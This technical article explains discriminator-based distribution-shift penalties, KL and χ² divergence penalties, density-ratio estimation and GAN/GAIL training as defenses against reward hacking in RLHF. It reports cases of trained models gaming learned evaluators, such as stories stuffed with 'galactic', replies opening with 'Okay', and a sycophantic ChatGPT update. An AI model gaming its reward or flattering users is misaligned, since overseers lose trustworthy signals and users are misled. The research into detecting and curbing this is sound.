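# Discriminator-based distribution-shift penalties and the adversarial training they create

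## Learned judges and the outputs they were trained on

A distribution-shift penalty lowers an AI model's reward during training when the model's outputs look unlike a set of reference outputs. In the discriminator-based version, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the model's outputs from the reference outputs, and the model loses reward for outputs that the discriminator recognizes as the model's. A model trained against a learned judge tends to find outputs that the judge overrates, and the penalty addresses this weakness. But it also rewards the model for producing outputs that the discriminator mistakes for reference outputs, so training becomes a contest between the two, as in generative adversarial networks.

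### How developers build a learned judge

A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't check whether a story is good or whether a counselor's reply would help. For such tasks, developers collect human judgments and fit a model to them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to imitate example answers. They then draw pairs of answers from it, ask people which answer in each pair they prefer, and fit a second model to those choices. Finally, they train the language model further by reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers, the second model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

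The *policy* is the model being trained, and mathematically it is a probability distribution over outputs. The *evaluator*, usually called a reward model in the literature, is the model that scores those outputs. The *true value* of an output is what developers want the score to measure, such as how good a story really is, and nobody can compute it during training. The *reference data* are the outputs that the policy should stay near, which in the simplest case are the outputs that people judged.

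Most evaluators of this kind use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers one answer to another as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Fitting adjusts the evaluator to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under the formula. The fitted evaluator returns a score for any output, including kinds that don't appear in the finite sample people judged.

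### A story-writing model and the word "galactic"

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short stories against an evaluator fitted to human preferences between stories. The evaluator's score kept rising over 200 training steps of 512 stories each, but the model's score on an outside creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the last step. By then almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

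In a parallel experiment, the evaluator was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences among counseling replies. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and the outside benchmark again fell, from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. Both benchmarks only estimate true value, so their declines alone would be modest evidence. The word counts are stronger evidence, because people who preferred one story to another were not asking for "galactic" in every story.

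An *exploit* is an output that the evaluator scores far above its true value. Researchers call the general phenomenon reward hacking or overoptimization. Baldo and colleagues point out that one reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless, and that the problem is how many replies do. *Distribution shift* means that the policy's outputs no longer occur in the same proportions as in the reference data. Wholly new kinds of output are the extreme case, but it is also a shift when a familiar kind becomes many times more common.

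Something similar happened in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a reward signal for a "Nerdy" chatbot personality tended to favor outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, and that the chatbot's use of these words spread to conversations without that personality. Whether or not the signal was based on human ratings, the policy also amplified a quirk of its reward.

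### Why a good average is no protection

A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose a policy can produce only three types of output.

| Output type | Frequency in reference data | Evaluator's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | −2 |

The evaluator scores A and B correctly but badly overrates C, which is an exploit. (Learned scores have no natural zero or unit, so the example puts score and true value on one scale to make them comparable.) Over the reference data, the score averages 0.63 and the true value 0.58, a gap most developers would be happy with. The evaluator would also do well on fresh pairs from the same data, because about 96% of pairs that contain two different types compare A with B, and it ranks all of those correctly. Yet a policy trained on the score alone ends up producing only C, with a score of 3 and a true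 value of −2.

On the way there, the average true value rises before it falls. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that score above the policy's current average, so A and C both gain at B's expense at first. In an idealized model, an amount t of training multiplies each type's probability by e^(t × score), and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. At t = 0.5, C makes up 3% of outputs and the average true value has risen from 0.58 to 0.63. At t = 1, C makes up 9% and the true value is 0.55, below where it began. At t = 2, C makes up 46% and the true value is −0.41. The average score rises from 0.63 to 0.79, 1.01 and 1.87 at the same points, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

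Ackermann and colleagues ran a toy experiment in which outputs were points on a plane. Their evaluator ranked samples from the starting policy accurately, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy changed. True reward again rose at first and then fell.

An output's score is its true value plus the evaluator's error, so a policy that maximizes the score selects for outputs the evaluator overrates as well as outputs that are good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, concludes that accuracy on held-out human comparisons cannot by itself guarantee a good result. Those comparisons come from the distribution before optimization, and optimization favors the few outputs where the error is greatest.

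Overrating an output does not always lead to this outcome. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), maximizing the score can end in reward hacking only if a bad output scores higher than the truly best one. C meets this condition because it scores 3 and A scores 1. If C had scored 0.9, the evaluator would still have overrated it by 2.9, but full optimization would have arrived at A. The error might still have slowed training, because 0.9 is between the starting average and A's score, and training can stall near bad outputs that score in that range.

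### Where the errors lie

Errors tend to be larger away from the reference data, because no human judgment constrains the score there. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They collected the responses that a policy produced during training and paired them with the starting model's responses to the same prompts. A response counted as unsupported if it contained even one token (a word or piece of a word) to which a model of the evaluator's training data gave zero probability. A more powerful "gold" model stood in for human judges. The evaluator picked the same winner as the gold model in 75.91% of comparisons between supported responses and 58.10% of comparisons between unsupported ones; guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew during training.

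In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on a score fitted to human preferences and got over-saturated pictures with distorted objects. They then checked the score against human annotations, using 202 pairs of images with one sound and one visibly flawed image in each. The score was higher for the sound image in 108 pairs (53%).

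Collecting more judgments of the starting model's answers may not help. Ackermann and colleagues show that when no setting of the evaluator's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly, the parameters that best fit preferences on the starting model's answers generally differ from those that best fit preferences on later answers, even with unlimited data from the starting model.

A classifier could in principle catch every exploit if exploits always lay far from the reference data, and there is some evidence that they do. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that, across 15 datasets and four language models, reward-hacked responses are clear outliers from the starting model's outputs in the internal representation of one type of evaluator, while normal responses cluster with those outputs.

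But evaluators also make errors on outputs like those they were trained on. The 75.91% accuracy that Dai and colleagues found means that the evaluator got about one comparison in four wrong on such outputs. Some errors arise by accident in training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes an evaluator that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Other errors come from the human raters. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey evidence that raters tend to favor long answers and answers that agree with them. An evaluator that fits those ratings well will learn both preferences, and keeping new outputs close to the rated ones won't correct them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a commercial example. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and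 thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies, and it named this as a likely contributor to a ChatGPT update that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger.

Closeness to an evaluator's training data may not even make the evaluator more certain. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies that earlier training had tied more or less tightly to a starting model. It found that the more tightly tied policies produced responses nearer to the evaluators' training data, but that a group of evaluators disagreed more about them. Disagreement is only an indirect sign of error, so this result casts doubt on the value of closeness but does not disprove it.

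C in the example lies between the two cases. It occurs in the reference data, but so rarely that misjudging it adds almost nothing to the evaluator's training loss.

### The remedy, and what it takes as reference data

The discriminator penalty targets exploits by their unusual frequency. Developers train a classifier alongside the policy to estimate whether an output came from the policy or the reference data. They then subtract a penalty from the evaluator's score when the classifier attributes the output to the policy. In the example, suppose C has grown from 1% of outputs to 46%. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of outputs from each source, an output of type C is now about 46 times as likely to come from the policy as from the reference data, so C receives a heavy penalty. A makes up 50% of the policy's outputs and 60% of the reference data, so it receives none. The procedure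 doesn't measure true value, so C would receive the same penalty even if it were excellent.

The argument for the remedy assumes that the reference data are the outputs people judged, because those outputs tie the score to human opinion. Published studies often use other reference data, and their results bear on the argument to different degrees. *Rank2Reward* (2024), on learning rewards from video, comes close to meeting the assumption. It combines a ranking learned from expert videos with a classifier that separates those videos from the policy's behavior, and its stated purpose is to penalize departures from the training distribution. Dai and colleagues do use the evaluator's own training set, but they penalize unsupported tokens directly, without a discriminator.

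Other studies use demonstrations as reference data. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to play chords under a live melody, using a learned reward for harmonic coherence and a discriminator that compares the model's chords with a dataset of existing music. An improvement there shows that a discriminator can pull a policy back toward realistic music. It doesn't show whether a discriminator would keep a policy within the range where human ratings are reliable, because the coherence reward did not come from human ratings. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses human-written answers as its reference data and pairs the discriminator with a verifier that checks correctness, so it has no learned judge of human preference for the policy to exploit.

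*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, the one developers have before they optimize anything. The score must correlate with true value over the base policy's behavior, and optimizing the score must yield less true value than the base policy had. The A/B/C example fits this definition if the reference data are the base policy's outputs, since the correlation is 0.59 and true value falls from 0.58 to −2. Where people judged samples from the base policy itself, as in the three-step procedure above, the judged outputs and the base-policy data come from the same distribution. In the paper's traffic simulation, the reward is average vehicle speed, and the base policy represents the ordinary driving a designer would have in mind when choosing that reward.

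Studies that use a teacher model's answers are furthest from the original problem. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using the discriminator as the reward model. Their results are evidence about whether a policy and a discriminator can train together stably, but they cannot show that a discriminator protects a separate evaluator, because the method has none.

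## What a discriminator measures and how it becomes a penalty

In the three-output example, C became about 46 times as frequent as it was in the reference data. That ratio was calculated from known frequencies. Nobody knows the frequencies of individual stories or chord progressions, because almost every output is unique, and developers have only samples from each source. A classifier can estimate the ratio from those samples without estimating either frequency separately.

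### From a classifier to a density ratio

Let p(x) be the probability of an output x under the policy and q(x) its probability under the reference data. The discriminator receives equal numbers of outputs from the two sources and returns D(x), its estimate of the probability that x came from the reference data. Training minimizes the logistic loss, which is −log D(x) for an output from the reference data and −log(1 − D(x)) for one from the policy, where log is the natural logarithm. A confident wrong estimate produces a much larger loss than a wrong estimate near 0.5.

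The output x turns up among the reference samples in proportion to q(x) and among the policy's samples in proportion to p(x). Its average contribution to the loss is therefore proportional to

−q(x) log D(x) − p(x) log(1 − D(x)).

Suppose the classifier is flexible enough to set D(x) separately for every output. The loss is then smallest where its derivative with respect to D(x) is zero:

p(x)/(1 − D(x)) − q(x)/D(x) = 0.

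The solution is D(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), so (1 − D(x))/D(x) = p(x)/q(x). The logarithm of this ratio, d(x) = log(p(x)/q(x)), is the *log density ratio*. The network usually outputs d(x) directly, and D(x) = 1/(1 + e^(d(x))). If d(x) is 0, the output is equally common in both sources, and if d(x) is 0.69, it is twice as common under the policy. When C grows from 1% to 46%, a perfect discriminator gives it D = 0.02 and d = 3.8. A falls from 60% to 50%, so its d is −0.18.

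The equal sample sizes matter a little, because using twice as many policy samples as reference samples raises every d(x) by log 2. This constant shift makes no difference to a penalty based on d, but it doubles one based on the ratio e^d.

Discriminators for text often compare two answers to the same prompt instead of classifying one answer at a time. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) train theirs with the Bradley–Terry formula to score a teacher model's answer above the policy's. They prove that the best possible score is again the log density ratio, here the teacher's probability over the policy's, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant drops out when the training algorithm compares several answers to one prompt. In their example, the teacher gives one kind of answer 80% of the time and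 another 20%, while the policy does the reverse. The best scores for the two kinds of answer then differ by log 16, or about 2.77.

### KL and χ² penalties

The simplest penalty subtracts a multiple of d(x) from the evaluator's score. The average of d(x) over the policy's outputs is the KL divergence between policy and reference data, so the penalty discourages that divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues also use the ratio itself, e^d(x). Its average over the policy's outputs, minus one, is the χ² divergence.

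With a perfect discriminator that keeps up with the policy, the example has an exact solution. The policy shifts probability toward outputs whose penalized score is above average, and it stops when all the outputs it still produces have the same penalized score. For a KL penalty of weight w, this means that p(x) is proportional to q(x) × e^(score/w). At w = 0.5 the policy settles at 50% A, 4% B and 46% C. C's score of 3 loses 0.5 × 3.82, which leaves 1.09. A's score of 1 gains 0.09, because A has become slightly less common than in the reference data, and it also ends at 1.09. B has become much rarer, and its score of 0 rises to the same value. The penalty has stopped training, but at a true value of −0.41. (This is where the idealized training without a penalty stood at t = 2. In general, a KL weight of w stops the policy at t = 1/w.)

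The χ² divergence is the sum of p(x)²/q(x), minus one, and the derivative of p²/q with respect to p is 2p/q. A χ² penalty of weight w therefore subtracts 2w times the density ratio from each output's score. At w = 0.5, the policy settles when the score minus the ratio is −0.37 for every type, which gives ratios of 1.37 for A, 0.37 for B and 3.37 for C.

| Penalty | A | B | C | Average score | Average true value |
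|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data, before training | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| KL, weight 1.2 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| χ², weight 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| KL, weight 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 1.87 | −0.41 |
| χ², weight 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 1.43 | 0.36 |

The second and third rows have the same average score, but the χ² policy has gained far more true value. Its score came mostly from replacing B with A, while more of the KL policy's score came from C. An output's final ratio grows exponentially with its score under a KL penalty but only linearly under a χ² penalty, so a rare output with a very high score does not become as common under χ². The gap widens as the evaluator's error grows. If the evaluator gave C a score of 6 instead of 3, C would make up 46% of outputs under the KL penalty of weight 1.2 and 6% under the χ² penalty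 of weight 0.5. A χ² penalty can still be too weak, as the last row shows.

Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the square root of the χ² divergence because that square root appears in a lower bound they prove on the change in true value. Taking the square root rescales the penalty as training goes on, but each output is still penalized in proportion to its ratio.

They compared the two divergences by training a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against a small evaluator and using a larger evaluator to estimate true value. Without a penalty, true value fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best weight for each divergence, the median of five runs was nearly the same, at 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for χ². The divergences differed more in reliability. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's, the χ² runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. The KL runs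 won between 12% and 54%, because one of the five had ended in reward hacking. Five runs is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the example's arithmetic.

### Bounded rewards, critics and cut-offs

Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a policy to copy demonstrations by using a discriminator as the reward. A common form of this reward is −log(1 − D(x)), which equals log(1 + q(x)/p(x)). It is large for outputs that the policy produces too rarely, 0.69 for outputs that are equally common in both sources, and close to zero for outputs that the policy produces far too often. This works when imitation is the only goal, because no other reward competes with it. It is a weak defense when added to an evaluator's score, because an exploit, however common it becomes, loses at most 0.69 times the weight compared with an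 output that occurs at its normal rate. In the example, C reaches 89% of outputs with a weight of 1 on this reward, but only 9% with a KL penalty of the same weight.

A discriminator trained on squared error instead of logistic loss has a similar ceiling. According to *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), the optimal discriminator's score is the difference between the two probabilities divided by their sum, which always lies between −1 and 1. This score carries the same information as the log density ratio, and any cut-off on one corresponds to a cut-off on the other. Used as a penalty, though, the score levels off while the log ratio keeps growing, so an output 46 times too common gets 0.96 and one 4,600 times too common gets barely more.

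The Wasserstein critic assigns a number to every output rather than estimating a ratio. The numbers for two outputs can differ by at most the distance between those outputs. Within this limit, training maximizes the critic's average on the reference data minus its average on the policy's outputs. The largest possible difference is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

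*Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (Yao, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) applies such a critic to problems like molecule design, where a learned predictor replaces expensive tests of candidates. A new design's critic score must be at least as high as the average for designs in the predictor's training data. The algorithm turns this constraint into a penalty and chooses the penalty's weight from 200 candidate settings during the search. Its average rank across the paper's tasks was 3.8, compared with 5.5 for the next best method.

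How well a critic works depends on how developers measure distance. Suppose A, B and C are all one unit apart. The critic's numbers for A and C can then differ by at most 1, so a penalty with a weight below 2 cannot offset C's two-point lead, and the policy ends up producing only C. With a weight above 3, the policy never leaves the reference distribution. If C is instead ten units from both A and B, and A and B stay one unit apart, a weight of 0.5 gives a much better result. The policy turns every B into an A but gains nothing from extra C's, and true value reaches 0.97. So a critic helps most against exploits that look very different from ordinary outputs. It may help less when the exploit is a small edit, such as adding "galactic" to one sentence of a story, because the edited story may be very close to the original.

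Developers can also reject outputs outright. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn et al., 2026) trains robots on two sets of demonstrations, one safe but often slow and the other fast but sometimes unsafe. A classifier compares the safe demonstrations with a larger unlabeled collection, and the estimated density ratio defines a safe region. The policy then imitates the fast demonstrations within that region. A divergence penalty toward the safe demonstrations would also have pushed the policy to be slow, but the cut-off restricts only where the policy may go, not how often it goes there. Seo and colleagues prove that a policy that satisfies the constraint exactly will, with high probability, never enter the unsafe region, but a real classifier only estimates where that region begins.

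A cut-off does not stop exploits that fall within the limit. In the example, rejecting every type that makes up less than 2% of the reference data removes C, and the policy settles on A, with a true value of 1. If the limit were 0.5%, C would pass, and with no other penalty the policy would produce only C. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* treats choosing the limit as a separate search problem. Its method keeps molecules within the region where several property predictors are reliable, and it adjusts the reliability required for each property to balance reliable predictions against good predicted values.

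### When the method needs a classifier

Most language-model training with a learned evaluator already includes a KL penalty, which is computed without a discriminator. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of these known probabilities. The training program computes each answer's log probability under both the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model. The difference is the exact log density ratio for that answer.

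This penalty measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model. That is the relevant distance only if people rated the starting model's answers. If they rated answers from other models or human writers, the policy can stay close to its starting model and still produce answers unlike any that people rated.

A classifier is useful when the reference data have no known density, as with human-written stories or recorded music. Companies that sell access to their models often return only text, as Ma and colleagues point out, so a developer who wants to stay near such a model's answers has samples but no probabilities. An alternative is to fit a density to the samples, as Dai and colleagues did to find unsupported tokens. This avoids training a discriminator against the policy, but it relies on probabilities for rare tokens, which are hard to estimate.

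Behavior that unfolds over many steps also requires a classifier. A robot's policy gives a known probability for each action in each state, but how often the robot reaches a state also depends on the environment. The distribution of states and actions that a policy visits is its *occupancy measure*, which can change a lot even when action probabilities change very little. Suppose a base policy takes an irreversible wrong turn with probability 0.1% at each step, and a new policy does so with probability 1%. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is only 0.014 per step, but after 100 steps the chance of having taken the wrong turn is 10% for the base policy and 63% for the new one.

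Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in a simulator of insulin treatment. One policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step because its reward counted the cost of insulin. Its action probabilities stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. A discriminator trained on visited states can detect the difference because those glucose levels hardly ever occur under the base policy.

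Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer to a prompt. In their language-model experiment, they computed both penalties directly from token probabilities. They expect the comparisons to diverge as developers train models on long conversations and tool use, where the next state also depends on how a user replies or what a tool returns.

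### When the policy and the reference data barely overlap

The derivation above assumes unlimited samples. With finite samples, a classifier can separate two sources almost perfectly and still give badly wrong density ratios. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, named this the density-chasm problem and found that it occurs when the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms).

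For example, an output with a log density ratio of 20 is about 485 million times as common under the policy as in the reference data. In a sample of realistic size, it will never appear among the reference outputs, and only its appearance there would penalize an estimate of 40 more than the correct estimate of 20. When the output appears in the policy sample, the loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for an estimate of 20 and 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for an estimate of 40, both practically zero. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) plots the loss for pairs of ten-dimensional Gaussian distributions, and it becomes flatter around its minimum as the two distributions grow more different.

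Rhodes and colleagues ruled out other explanations with a deliberately easy test. They compared a very narrow bell curve with a broad one, using a classifier that had one adjustable parameter and could represent the true ratio exactly. With 10,000 samples from each curve, the best-fitting parameter was still far from the correct one. Over the range they tested, the number of samples had to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly.

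Long outputs easily cross the 20-nat line. If the policy gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability about 10% higher than the reference distribution does, the log density ratio of the whole answer is already near 20. The χ² divergence grows even faster. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the ratios at successive steps are independent and follow the same distribution, the χ² divergence of an n-step sequence is (1 + d)ⁿ − 1, where d is the single-step divergence. A divergence of 0.1 per step becomes about 13,800 over 100 steps. Comparing occupancy measures avoids this multiplication because it compares individual states and actions, not whole sequences. But if the policy produces something that has zero probability under the reference distribution, the ratio doesn't exist and no method can recover it.

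A penalty can tolerate some of this error. If the policy has drifted far away, any large penalty will push it back, whether the true log ratio was 30 or 40. Errors that differ between outputs are more harmful, because the policy will move toward outputs whose ratios the discriminator underestimates. A χ² penalty magnifies these errors, since an error of 2 in the log ratio becomes a factor of 7.4 in the ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues had to clip the discriminator's contribution to the reward because numerical errors otherwise stopped training. Making the limit ten times larger or smaller barely changed the results. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) develop a related method that trains a policy against the worst true reward compatible with the evaluator, and they report that its robustness depends critically on accurate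 estimates of the occupancy measure.

Rhodes and colleagues address this by dividing the gap into smaller steps. They build a chain of intermediate datasets by blending samples from the two sources, or by splicing parts of one sample into another when the data are discrete, as text is. A classifier then estimates the ratio between each pair of neighboring datasets, and multiplying these ratios gives the ratio between the two original sources. A log ratio of 40 might become ten log ratios of about 4, each of which a classifier can learn from ordinary samples. They accurately estimated divergences of more than 30 nats this way.

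Later work has varied the chain. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) replaces the separate two-way classifiers with one classifier that distinguishes all the distributions. Other methods use a continuous path between the two distributions and add up the change in log probability along it. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) tested such methods on problems with true values of 10, 20, 30 and 40 nats. An existing method was accurate up to 20 nats but returned 32.4 when the true value was 40. The paper's new method returned 40.5 for the same value with one choice of path and training settings, but with another it returned 48.4 when the true value was 20 and 15.4 when it was 40. Path methods are also slow to evaluate, and *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) approximates the whole sum in a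 single step.

Another approach changes what the discriminator compares. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) compares one distribution with an equal mixture of both, so the ratio can never exceed 2. The estimate is more stable where data are sparse, which is where neural networks tend to extrapolate badly. As a penalty, though, it would share the weakness of the other bounded scores, because it hardly separates a large shift from an enormous one. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, give the discriminator the features that a pretrained network extracts from each image instead of the raw image. They argue that a discriminator given raw images might separate real from generated ones by irrelevant artifacts and never produce a useful ratio. They used the log density ratio as the reward for an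 image generator, and a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images fell from 9.38 to 2.62 for one model. However, such a discriminator can detect only the differences that the features preserve.

Developers can at least check for the problem by plotting histograms of the estimated log ratios for samples from each source, as *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) suggests. If the two histograms don't overlap, the estimates are unreliable. The paper's own method struggles when the two distributions share little support.

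Most of these remedies were designed for two fixed distributions. A policy changes with every update, so a chain of intermediate datasets would need constant rebuilding. Starting with good overlap and preserving it takes less work. Laidlaw and colleagues started their policies from the base policy in the traffic, glucose and pandemic simulators. In the glucose simulator, they could calculate the exact log ratios for a policy trained with the penalty, and the discriminator's estimates were close to the exact values. A policy that starts far from its reference data, such as a language model with human-written text as the reference, lacks this initial overlap.

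## The game among policy, discriminator and evaluator

A discriminator's density ratios are correct only for the policy whose outputs it was trained on. Each policy update changes the policy's outputs, so developers usually keep training the discriminator. Each discriminator update in turn changes the policy's reward, so the two models train against each other. Researchers first studied this arrangement without an evaluator, to generate images and imitate behavior.

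### Generative adversarial networks

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained one neural network, the generator, to produce images and another, the discriminator, to tell those images from real ones. They compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with competition improving both until the counterfeits pass for real money. The generator corresponds to the policy, and the real images correspond to the reference data.

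Both networks train on a single quantity:

V = (average of log D(x) over the reference data) + (average of log(1 − D(x)) over the policy's outputs).

V is the negative of the discriminator's logistic loss. Discriminator updates raise V and policy updates lower it, so training is a *minimax* game. Its solution is the policy that minimizes V when the discriminator always responds by maximizing it.

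The discriminator's best response to a given policy is D(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). With that discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their equal mixture. The divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical, so V reaches its minimum of −log 4, about −1.39, only when the policy reproduces the reference distribution exactly. D(x) is then 1/2 for every output, and the discriminator does no better than chance.

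In practice, the training program repeatedly draws a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones, updates the discriminator k times, and then updates the generator once. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1. Training the discriminator to completion before every generator update would take too much computation, and with a finite dataset the discriminator would overfit. A few updates are enough to keep it near its best response, provided the generator changes slowly. If the generator trains too long against an outdated discriminator, it can collapse onto a few outputs.

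They also trained the generator to maximize log D(x) instead of minimizing log(1 − D(x)). Both objectives have the same end point, but early in training the discriminator rejects generated images with near certainty, and log(1 − D(x)) is then almost flat, so it gives the generator little guidance. At D(x) = 0.01, a small change in the discriminator's raw output changes log D(x) 99 times as much as log(1 − D(x)).

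### Imitating behavior

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, arrived at the same game from inverse reinforcement learning. That method looks for a cost function that the demonstrator's behavior minimizes, then trains a policy to minimize the same function. Ho and Ermon proved that if the cost function can take any form, these two stages produce a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. A program could therefore match occupancy measures directly, without finding a cost function first.

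Exact matching makes no sense with a finite set of recordings, because the policy would have to avoid every combination of state and action that happens not to appear in them. Ho and Ermon allowed deviations at a price. They chose the price so that, up to a constant, it equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which a discriminator can estimate. The result, known as GAIL, is the minimax game above with state–action pairs in place of images and an optional bonus for randomness in the policy's actions. (Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that a pair came from the policy, so their formulas have D and 1 − D the other way round.)

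An image generator can learn from gradients backpropagated through the discriminator. This is impossible when the outputs are words or when the next state depends on an environment with unknown dynamics. GAIL instead uses reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's output as the reward. Each round, it runs the policy, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, and takes one policy step that limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies. This limit keeps noisy gradient estimates from changing the policy too much.

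Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. On most of the larger ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the hardest, a humanoid body, it matched the demonstrator at every dataset size, while ordinary supervised imitation never got above 60%. The method needed a lot of simulation, about as much as training the demonstrators from the true reward.

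### Adding the evaluator's score

A shift penalty puts the evaluator's score back into the policy's objective. Before training, developers fit the evaluator to human judgments, freeze it, and choose a penalty weight w. With a KL penalty, the loop then runs as follows.

1. The policy produces a batch of outputs.
2. The evaluator gives each output x a score s(x).
3. The discriminator trains for one or more steps on these outputs and an equal number of reference outputs, using the logistic loss.
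4. The discriminator estimates the log density ratio d(x) for each of the policy's outputs, and the program computes the reward s(x) − w × d(x).
5. A reinforcement learning update makes outputs with above-average reward more likely.
6. The program returns to step 1.

Training updates the policy and the discriminator but not the evaluator, so the evaluator's errors stay the same size however long the loop runs. The discriminator never receives the evaluator's score.

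The policy update in step 5 treats d(x) as fixed, even though changing the policy changes d(x). This is harmless with a KL penalty because probabilities sum to one, so for a small update the changes in log p(x) average to zero over the policy's outputs. The effect does not cancel with a χ² penalty, which is why that penalty has a factor of 2.

The game is at equilibrium when neither the policy nor the discriminator can do better while the other stays fixed. Suppose for now that the policy can give any probability to any output, and the discriminator can return any value for it. At equilibrium, the discriminator then returns d(x) = log(p(x)/q(x)), and all the outputs the policy produces have equal penalized scores. The policy must also produce every output that occurs in the reference data. If it dropped one, that output's density ratio would be zero and its log ratio minus infinity, so the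 policy could earn an unlimited reward by bringing it back.

Only the KL solution from the previous section, with p(x) proportional to q(x) × e^(s(x)/w), meets these conditions. This policy also maximizes the average score minus w times the KL divergence, so when the players are unrestricted, the game has the same single solution as an ordinary penalized optimization.

At that solution, unlike at the end point of a GAN, the discriminator can still do better than chance. In the three-output example with a KL weight of 1.2, A (73%) and C (6%) are more common in the policy's outputs than in the reference data, and B (21%) is less common. The discriminator's best rule is to attribute every A and C to the policy and every B to the reference data. This rule is right for 79% of the policy's outputs and 39% of the reference outputs, or 59% overall.

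In a GAN, a discriminator accuracy of 59% would mean that training was unfinished. Here it is permanent, because any change that lowered the penalty would lower the evaluator's score by more. Some of the remaining shift is an improvement. Of the 18 percentage points that B lost, 13 went to A, which really is better, and 5 went to the exploit. The discriminator's accuracy does not distinguish the improvement from the exploit, as a comparison of the penalties shows.

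| Penalty or reward | Discriminator's best accuracy | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, before training | 50% | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| KL, weight 1.2 | 59% | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| χ², weight 0.5 | 62% | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| KL, weight 0.5 | 72% | 1.87 | −0.41 |
| GAIL reward −log(1 − D), weight 1 | 94% | 2.75 | −1.68 |

The χ² policy is easier to detect than the first KL policy, but it is better because more of its shift goes from B to A. In the last row, the discriminator identifies the source of an output 94% of the time, but its bounded reward is too weak to limit C. An accuracy near 50% is also ambiguous, because the policy may have hardly moved or may have moved in ways this classifier misses.

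### Why training may not reach the solution

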